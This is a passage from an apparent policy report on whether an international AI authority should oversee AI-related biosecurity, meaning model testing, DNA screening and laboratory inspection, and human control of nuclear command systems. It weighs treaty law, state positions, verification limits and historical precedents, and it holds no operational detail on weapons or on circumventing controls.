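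AI might well help analysts find suspicious patterns in trade records or publications. But someone would still have to visit the site to check them, and the United States had shown no sign of accepting such visits. At the August 2026 session, its delegates questioned a reference to "legally-binding" verification measures.

By the end of that session, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, at least informally, but every part remains provisional until they accept the whole. They were still divided over export restrictions, the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has followed these meetings for years, quotes the Italian ambassador's warning that the whole process "risks imploding" without agreement. Some delegates were already wondering privately whether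 a different forum might work better. Guthrie thought the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be an obvious choice.

The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the convention still had no permanent scientific body, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). If the session succeeds, it would create new mechanisms to address the first two gaps, but only another group to keep discussing verification. The members' next review conference is in 2027, and the one after that is not due until 2032.

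### Who does the work now

| Who | What they do | What they can require |
|---|---|---|
| The convention's support unit | Organises meetings and collects states' yearly reports, with about four staff | Nothing |
| UN Secretary-General | Investigates alleged use of biological weapons with borrowed experts | Little, since the host state can refuse access |
| WHO | Tracks outbreaks, advises on laboratory safety, inspects the two laboratories that officially hold smallpox virus | Reports of possible emergencies |
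| National governments | License laboratories, control exports, write rules on synthetic DNA | Compliance on their own territory |
| Australia Group | Coordinates the export controls of dozens of countries | Nothing, as it is informal |
| Industry groups and non-profits | Screen DNA orders and develop screening software | Only what their members or users accept |
| AI companies, national institutes and private testers | Test models for biological risk | Varies, but mostly voluntary |

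The convention's support unit may grow. CBW Events (2026) reported that delegates agreed in February to give it a larger role but left the number of new staff blank.

None of these bodies routinely inspects the world's laboratories, but an AI authority that tried to fill this gap would face opposition. The convention's members have argued for more than thirty years about who should inspect biological sites and how, and many would see an AI body's claim to the job as an attempt to bypass them. The WHO would object to losing part of its role in laboratory safety.

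### How DNA screening works

Synthetic DNA needs separate treatment because making it is often the step that turns a computer design into physical material. A customer sends a company the genetic sequence it wants, and screening software compares that sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether the order makes sense. They can refuse the order or tell the authorities.

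*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, by the American think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the point where controls would do the most good, partly because a few companies and countries supply the more complex orders. Many of the large companies have voluntarily screened orders since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Non-profits such as IBBIS in Geneva and SecureDNA in Switzerland offer screening tools, and an international technical standard has existed since 2024.

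Government rules are patchier. Big Think reports that Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024 and may make screening compulsory, and that the European Union has proposed safeguards in its Biotech Act. In the United States, a 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but President Trump ordered it revised in May 2025.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that traditional screening can miss sequences designed by AI. Another worry is that laboratories with benchtop machines could make some of their DNA themselves instead of ordering it from the companies.

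IFP estimates that screening needs to cover about 80 per cent of commercial suppliers to reduce the risk meaningfully, provided buyers can't tell which suppliers screen. A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid the checks.

The Financial Action Task Force gets much of its influence by publishing lists of countries that fall short of its standards. If an AI authority did the same for DNA screening, it would show criminals where they could order DNA without adequate checks. It would have to either keep its assessments confidential, which would weaken the pressure on governments, or bring nearly every supplier into the system before publishing anything.

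### Applying the five questions

The last premise, consent, depends heavily on what the authority would do. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". That is a fair judgement about binding controls on states, but too sweeping for shared tests or technical standards. The table evaluates each of the three jobs using the five questions for any extension.

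| Question | Testing AI models | Tools, data and DNA | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it lawful? | Yes, if the treaty covers risks from AI | Yes for AI tools, but DNA and data need an explicit power | Only if states agree to it by treaty |
| Do the states that matter want it? | They want the tests, but the US opposes outside oversight | Probably for voluntary standards, doubtful for binding rules | No |
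| Can anyone check compliance? | Largely, for companies' own models | For DNA companies, yes. For free software, hardly | Poorly |
| Does another body do the work? | Only national institutes and private groups | Several, mostly voluntary | The convention has the subject but no inspectors |
| Will the people under inspection tolerate it? | Leading companies already accept some testing | Large DNA companies probably, universities less so | Drug companies and biodefence laboratories would resist |

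#### Testing AI models

An AI authority could credibly take on biosecurity, and its founders should write that role into the treaty from the start so that adding it later isn't mandate creep. Britain and the United States both kept biological testing when they renamed their AI institutes in 2025, so they evidently see a use for it.

American opposition to outside oversight is the main obstacle. The authority could begin by agreeing on common testing methods and letting national institutes apply them. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* proposes something similar for biological design tools, with the American centre leading the tests and the international network of institutes supporting it. For open models, the tests would have to come before release, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

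The authority should also limit its tests to what members of the public could do with a model. If it assessed what a country's army could do with one, it would be judging that country's intentions. Paxton argues in the NTI article that rivalry over AI could also make China more suspicious of American intentions on biological weapons. An international report that a Chinese or American model was suitable for weapons work could easily add to that suspicion.

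#### Design tools, data and DNA

On biosecurity, the authority could reasonably give advice and help write standards, but it should leave enforcement to national governments. Biological design tools are the easiest of the three subjects to justify including because they are AI models. The authority could test the few that seem most dangerous and warn developers before they publish. Licensing all of them would bring thousands of academic biologists under an AI treaty and would not remove the tools already on the internet.

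Sensitive data would be harder for an AI authority to handle. Some developers of biological models leave data on dangerous viruses out of their training sets, and an international standard could encourage others to do so. But the WHO's members want to share pathogen data faster, so that laboratories can respond to outbreaks. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) reports that they were still negotiating the terms in September. An AI authority that independently restricted the same data would interfere in a dispute between rich and poor countries that has already held up the pandemic agreement.

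The authority could contribute most to DNA screening by testing the software against AI-designed sequences in secure conditions and telling its maintainers which sequences the software missed. This technical work needs AI expertise, gives the authority no power over DNA companies, and would probably attract little opposition. Governments already have the legal powers to make companies screen orders, and they could agree to use those powers without having an AI body carry out inspections.

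#### Laboratories

The authority should not inspect laboratories. States could lawfully give it that power by treaty, but the United States rejected a modest version of the idea in 2001, and the working group's members have spent four years without even agreeing to start negotiating one. If its founding treaty included laboratory inspections, the authority might lose members that would otherwise have accepted inspections of data centres.

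International inspection of biological sites has two precedents, and neither would transfer well to an AI authority. The WHO's inspections of the smallpox laboratories work because there are only two, one in Russia and one in the United States, and both governments agreed to the inspections. In Iraq, UN inspectors uncovered a biological weapons programme in 1995, partly by noticing that the country had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals needed. But they had sweeping rights that the Security Council had imposed after a war.

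A deliberate epidemic could persuade governments to accept biological inspections, as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program persuaded them to strengthen nuclear safeguards. Even then, they would need inspectors who understood fermenters, vaccine production and laboratory records. Giving the Biological Weapons Convention its own inspectors would make more sense than training an AI authority's staff to do the job.

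### The gap between AI and biology

The best argument against this division of work is that a single attack could involve steps overseen by different bodies. An attacker could take advice from a chatbot, use a free design tool, buy DNA abroad and work in an ordinary laboratory. Each step might look harmless to the body watching it, and only someone who saw all of them would recognise the danger. AI testers also need laboratory evidence, since the novices who did well on computer-based problems might have done no better than anyone else in a laboratory.

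*Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), a commentary published by the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that measures under the convention must cover the full range of biological threats, including those from AI. This is a strong reason to connect AI and biosecurity, but it could support bringing AI expertise into the convention as much as giving an AI authority responsibility for biosecurity.

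Extending the AI authority's powers to laboratories would not close the gap if the most important states refused to let it in. A joint programme would make better use of the access each body already has. The IAEA and the UN's food agency have run one on nuclear methods in farming since 1964, and ZODIAC later built on some of that work. The food agency and the WHO have also written food standards together since the 1960s.

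A programme on AI and biology could handle a problem in this way:

1. The AI authority's testers find that a model helps users get round DNA screening.
2. They tell the developer, and the programme passes a confidential warning to the groups that maintain screening software.
3. Those groups test their software and correct any weakness.
4. If DNA companies have already received suspicious orders, they report them to their own governments, which decide whether to investigate.
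5. The programme informs the WHO if there is any sign of an outbreak.

None of these steps requires a new right to enter laboratories. The programme should have its own budget, as the OPCW's attribution team did. It should not depend on the Security Council for renewal, because a single veto ended the joint UN and OPCW investigation in Syria.

But joint programmes are often slow, and each partner can assume that the other is dealing with a problem. Governments would need to put one named official in charge of any problem not clearly assigned to either partner. They would also need a suitable biological partner. The WHO has the staff but no longer has the United States as a member, and the convention's support unit is too small to do much. If the Geneva talks produce a permanent scientific body, it would be a natural partner for advice. Otherwise, the programme would have to rely on the WHO,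 national regulators and the non-profits that already work on screening.

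## Could an AI authority take on nuclear command?

The systems a country would use to order a nuclear strike are far more closed than biological laboratories, which answer to national regulators and in some cases already let foreign inspectors in. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. None of them has let an international body inspect how it would decide to use them.

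An AI authority could try to work on nuclear command in three ways:

- It could adopt a shared rule that humans decide on any use of nuclear weapons.
- It could host a voluntary exchange of testing methods and incident reports.
- It could send inspectors to examine the command systems.

Governments can agree on the rule without an AI authority, and inspections would probably fail even if governments allowed them. The authority could contribute to the exchange, mostly by publishing its own tests.

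### The four parts of nuclear command

Nuclear command begins with early warning. Satellites look for the heat of a missile launch, and radars pick it up some minutes later. AI could help separate real launches from other sources of heat, but it learns from examples, and nobody has data from a large nuclear attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight on high clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles.

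When a missile warning arrives, officers have to assess whether it is real, who launched the missiles and where they are going. In November 1979, American screens showed a huge Soviet attack because exercise data had got into the live system. Staff checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing. AI could combine such sources in seconds, which might give leaders more time to think. It might also give them a summary that sounds certain but contains an error nobody has time to trace.

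In most nuclear-armed states, the decision to launch nuclear weapons belongs to a political leader. The American president can order a strike alone. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine can take much less, so a leader who wants to fire before the missiles land may have under ten minutes to decide. AI could suggest options or predict how the enemy would respond.

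Finally, the order has to reach crews in silos, submarines and aircraft, who check its codes before they act. AI could route messages around damaged links or detect intruders. In the 1980s the Soviet Union automated some of this work with Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation if the country's leaders died. Once someone had switched it on, Perimeter checked for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the leadership. If it found both, it could pass the power to launch to a small crew in a bunker. A human would still have made the decision, but it would have been someone in that crew instead of the country's leader, and the crew would have known very little about what had happened.

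### What governments have promised

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. A new president can replace the review, but Congress wrote a similar policy into a defence law in December 2024. Britain and France have promised "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". No other state can enforce these national policies.

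On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments put this in writing, but as a leaders' statement rather than a treaty. It also covers much less than the Western policies because it concerns only the decision, so a country could fully automate its early warning and assessment and still comply.

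#### The General Assembly vote

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico proposed, demands that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that rule out AI starting a decision on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they apply those policies. Like almost all Assembly resolutions, it isn't binding.

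The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to its records. Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States had voted against it in committee a month earlier (Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). No nuclear weapons state voted for the resolution (*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, 2026, from RSIS, a Singapore research school).

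Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution even though it was close to their own policies. The clearest American explanation concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Britain and France evidently did not share that fear, because they were not among the five states that opposed the companion resolution or the five that abstained. It passed with 167 votes, the United Nations reported.

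Britain and France were therefore probably objecting to the nuclear text itself. France's *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), given on behalf of all three Western nuclear powers and covering that year's nuclear resolutions as a group, called the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) the foundation for a world without nuclear weapons. Britain and France may have preferred to discuss AI within the NPT. They may also have disliked a demand that covered whole command systems and asked them to report on their policies.

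Some supporters also had reservations. Zimbabwe's *Explanation of the vote after the vote* (2025) stressed that human control was not a licence to use nuclear weapons. The concern is fair, because a rule about who may start a nuclear war can be read as permission to start one.

#### The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Members of the NPT took up human control again at their review conference in New York in April and May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that many states supported the draft's wording on human control and several wanted it strengthened. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that a later draft called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". On 21 May the conference president replaced this with a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

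Russia had objected that the wording was unnecessary. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) argues that the removal of the wording shows that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. That may be true of Russia, but InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the wording in earlier drafts, so the conference is weak evidence about the other four nuclear-armed members. The conference then became the third in a row to end without an agreed document (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). The main public dispute was over Iran, not AI.

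#### The talks between Trump and Xi

The United States and China made more progress on their own. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. These are separate items on the published list, and it is unclear from the list whether an "AI incident" includes a military one. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) also treats the channel and the military talks as distinct.

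Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He presented this as one of the trip's main achievements.

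The agreement Bessent described does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report does not mention military or nuclear decisions either. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

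Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional operations, but vaguer. He did not mention nuclear weapons, and a human can be "involved" in an operation without controlling it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the agreement in writing. If they do, they would be wise to keep the 2024 wording on nuclear weapons and add the earlier stages of command.

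### The case for giving the subject to an AI authority

An advocate of a wider mandate would need to establish four premises:

1. AI can make a mistaken launch more likely even if a human gives the order.
2. Governments cannot tell whether their rivals are keeping their promises about human control.
3. An AI authority would know things about AI failures that armed forces do not.
4. Nuclear-armed states would let the authority close enough to use that knowledge.

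The first premise is true, and a calculation shows why. Suppose that the chance of a real attack beginning in a given hour is $p$, that a warning system detects a real attack with probability $d$, and that it gives a false alarm with probability $f$. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

$$P = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

If $p$ is one in ten million, $d$ is 99 per cent and $f$ is one in 100,000, the system gives a false alarm about once every eleven years, and only about 1 per cent of its alarms are real. These numbers are invented, but most alarms would be false across a fairly wide range of values, because attacks are so much rarer than errors.

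Adding a second system helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same figures, an alarm from both systems would be real 99.9 per cent of the time. But if shared software or training data made the second system repeat one in ten of the first one's false alarms, an alarm from both would be real only about 9 per cent of the time. A leader who heard that the two systems agreed could not work out in a few minutes whether their errors were independent. A country could therefore keep a human in charge of the decision and still increase the risk of a mistaken war.

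AI could also reduce the risk, for example by recognising reflections like the one that fooled the Soviet satellites in 1983. Nobody outside the armed forces concerned knows which effect is larger, and those forces may not know either.

The second premise is mostly true, since the promises include no way to verify them. But it is less alarming than it sounds, because few leaders want a machine, or an officer, to be able to start a nuclear war without them. The exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. Such a government's rivals would benefit most from outside reassurance, but that government would also be the least likely to allow inspections.

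The third premise is partly true. An authority that tested many advanced models would learn when they become overconfident and whether different models make the same mistakes. Armed forces that adapt commercial models could use these results. The authority would know much less about systems that armed forces train on secret radar and satellite data.

The fourth premise fails for anything beyond advice. States guard even their civilian nuclear plants from outside control. In *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework*, Nilsson (2025), who used to run the International Atomic Energy Agency's office for protecting such plants, calls that work "a solely national responsibility". Governments that take this view of power stations are unlikely to give a new body authority over nuclear command.

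### What an inspector would have to see

Even if governments agreed to inspections, an inspector would have to establish several things to confirm that a human decides, and each would reveal something useful to an enemy.

| What the inspector has to confirm | What the inspector needs to see | What an enemy could learn |
|---|---|---|
| No launch order can bypass people | Every link that can carry an order, including the backups | Which links to cut |
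| Software cannot issue an order itself | The programs on each machine and how they respond to lost contact | Flaws to exploit, and signals the system ignores |
| Crews would reject a false order | How crews check that an order is genuine | How to forge an order or block a real one |
| The person has a real choice | Screens, procedures and timings from drills | How fast the country can respond, and from where |

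Confirming that no order can bypass people is especially hard because the inspection fails if it misses a single hidden link. A nuclear inspector can count the fuel rods in a store and check the number against the records, but an inspector of command systems would have to prove that no such link exists anywhere in a network that has many spare routes so that it can survive a nuclear war. Some of those routes lead to submarines, whose safety depends on keeping their locations secret.

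Even an inspector with full access would also struggle to confirm that a person has a real choice. An officer who has one minute to respond to a screen showing a 97 per cent chance of attack is formally in control, but may have no other information and may have learned in training that the software is nearly always right. The inspector could record that the officer pressed the button, but would find it hard to judge how much of the decision was the officer's own.

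#### Software that changes the next day

Monthly checks on highly enriched uranium work because a state needs time to turn the material into a bomb, but it could install different software in minutes.

A government would also have no reason to run the forbidden software in peacetime. It could keep a system that requires human approval for years, pass every inspection, and switch to an automatic one during a crisis. To catch the switch, inspectors would have to stay on site throughout the crisis, when the government would have the most reason to remove them. Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites, which are much less sensitive than a nuclear command post.

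An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and check it again at the next visit. But armed forces have to update their software often, especially to fix weaknesses that hackers could exploit. Inspectors would have to either approve every update, which could leave a known weakness open for weeks, or accept that the fingerprint would keep changing for legitimate reasons.

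### Whether an information barrier would help

The Trilateral Initiative's information barrier would have reduced secret measurements of plutonium to a pass or a fail. A similar device could compare a program's fingerprint with an approved one and show the inspector a green or red light without revealing the program.

This would protect some secrets, but plutonium is much easier to test than human control, because experts could agree in advance on the physical properties that matter. Human control depends on a whole system of people, machines and procedures, so measuring one machine cannot establish it. Someone would also have to read the original program before approving its fingerprint, which would expose the secrets the barrier was supposed to protect.

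A country could in principle prove mathematically that its program never sends a launch order without a human command, and cryptographers have methods for proving such things without revealing the program to foreign inspectors. But the proof would apply only to the program, not to the missile force, and the country could show inspectors one computer and use another.

It would be more practical to inspect the last physical step. In American missile silos, officers launch by turning switches by hand. Inspectors could test a sealed circuit to confirm that no launch signal gets through until someone has turned them. A country might find this worth demonstrating voluntarily, because a switch is harder to replace than software. But the test would prove only that a person carries out the final step. The officers are following an order, and they cannot know whether a human or a faulty warning system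 was behind it.

### How rivals have shared warnings before

The United States and Russia have often reassured each other about nuclear accidents without inspecting each other's command systems. Under a 1971 agreement, each must notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war.

The closest precedent for AI involved another software problem. In 1999 the American and Russian governments worried that computers would misread the year 2000 and produce false warnings. Over the New Year, Russian officers sat beside American officers at an air force base in Colorado and watched shared data on missile launches, and neither country had to show the other its software. The officers saw Russia fire short-range missiles at Chechnya, and no alarm followed.

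In 2000 the two presidents agreed to set up a permanent centre of this kind in Moscow. It never opened, at first because officials could not agree on taxes and legal liability, and later because relations worsened. Sharing warnings therefore depends on political goodwill, but much less than inspections would need.

Reports also have to reach the people who need them. In January 1995 Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian scientific rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the case he would have used to order a strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. An international body that collected AI incident reports in an office in Geneva could easily have the same problem. A direct line between military command centres would be quicker.

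### Applying the five questions

| Question | Shared rule on human decisions | Exchange of methods and incident reports | Inspection of command systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it lawful? | Only if the authority's treaty covers military AI | Yes for general methods, but military reports need an explicit power | Only if each nuclear-armed state agrees |
| Do the states that matter want it? | Some have made the promise themselves, but none voted for the UN version | The US and China want a channel of their own | No |
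| Can anyone check compliance? | No | Others can repeat a published test, but not find an unreported incident | Hardly |
| Does another body do the work? | The UN Assembly and NPT meetings discuss it, and leaders make their own statements | Bilateral channels do part of it | No |
| Will the people under inspection tolerate it? | Nobody is under inspection | Probably, if each country chooses what to share | No |

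Given the 1996 opinion on the WHO, the founders of an AI authority would need to grant it power over nuclear command explicitly. The UN's present AI bodies are limited to civilian AI, and the 2025 resolution asks governments to develop common measures through disarmament bodies and meetings under the relevant treaties, rather than through an AI authority.

#### The shared rule

A rule that nobody can check may still be useful. It gives officers a reason to object if a minister wants to automate too much, and it makes an open policy of automatic launch more embarrassing. But it works only if the nuclear-armed states accept it as their own. The United States and China accepted such a rule in 2024 without an international body. When the Assembly demanded one a year later, no nuclear-armed state voted in favor. Another version of the rule from an AI authority would add little and might give the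 authority's largest members a reason to quarrel with it.

Sethi and Samudra would probably reply that the nuclear-armed states will not act unless others push them. This argument has some merit, since the states without nuclear weapons kept the subject on the agenda in both 2025 and 2026. They can keep doing so through the UN and the NPT, where a refusal by the nuclear-armed states doesn't endanger inspections of data centres.

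#### The exchange

An AI authority could publish methods for testing any system that has to recognise rare and dangerous events. The methods could measure, for example, how often two models make the same mistake, or how quickly people stop questioning a system that is usually right. The authority could also collect incident reports from civilian work with similar problems, such as air traffic control and power grids. Military staff could read this material without revealing what systems they use.

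The authority could do that under its general power to test AI, without a nuclear mandate, so a government could hardly call it overreach. Reports of actual military incidents should go through the Chinese-American channel or direct military lines, because a state will not tell a hundred members that its missile warning system has just failed.

This arrangement would leave out seven nuclear-armed states, including Russia. Russia and the United States have fewer regular reasons to talk now that no treaty limits their strategic weapons. An AI authority could not repair that relationship, but Russia's armed forces could also use the methods it published.

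#### Inspections

The authority should not seek the power to inspect nuclear command systems. Members would have to reveal their most secret information, and even with full access the authority could not reliably predict what would happen in a crisis. If the United States, China and Russia left over the demand, the authority would no longer oversee most of the advanced AI it was set up to regulate, and it would still have no access to their command systems.

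### Whether silence would damage the authority

Critics of this restraint could object that an authority that inspects companies' chatbots but ignores nuclear weapons has its priorities backwards. States without nuclear weapons might resent having to open their data centres while the strongest members keep their most dangerous software to themselves. Many of them already make a similar complaint about the NPT, and Sethi and Samudra think the imbalance is eroding that treaty's foundations.

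The IAEA is the best evidence that a body can survive such an imbalance. It has never controlled the arsenals of nuclear-armed states, yet nearly every state has a safeguards agreement with it. Egypt has refused the Additional Protocol because of the imbalance, but it still accepts ordinary inspections. An AI authority would probably lose some goodwill by leaving nuclear command to the states that hold it, but it could lose the members whose AI matters most if it claimed that command for itself.

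The votes at the UN also suggest that support shrinks quickly when a proposal turns to nuclear command. In the same session, 167 states voted for the resolution on military AI in general and 118 for the one on nuclear command, though the two texts also differed in other ways. At least 35 of the 44 states that abstained on nuclear command must have had no nuclear weapons, so many governments were reluctant to support the resolution even though they had no nuclear command systems of their own. Neither resolution asked for inspections, which would have been harder still to accept.

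The reply is therefore stronger than the objection, but it justifies only a narrow exclusion. If a treaty exempted everything military, a government could put a large civilian training run under its defence ministry to keep inspectors out. Founders should exempt the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry nuclear orders, and leave large data centres under the ordinary rules, whoever owns them. Defence ministries would resist this, and negotiators might have to let them keep a model's purpose secret as long as they report how much computing power they used to train it.

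The authority would also need a rule for flaws it finds by accident. Suppose its testers discover that a widely used commercial model misreads certain images with high confidence. Some country's armed forces may have adapted that model for early warning. If the testers warned every member at once, they might also show an enemy how to trigger a false alarm. They could tell the developer first, let it send a fix to all its customers, and publish the details later. The armed forces could then fix their systems without revealing that they had used the model.
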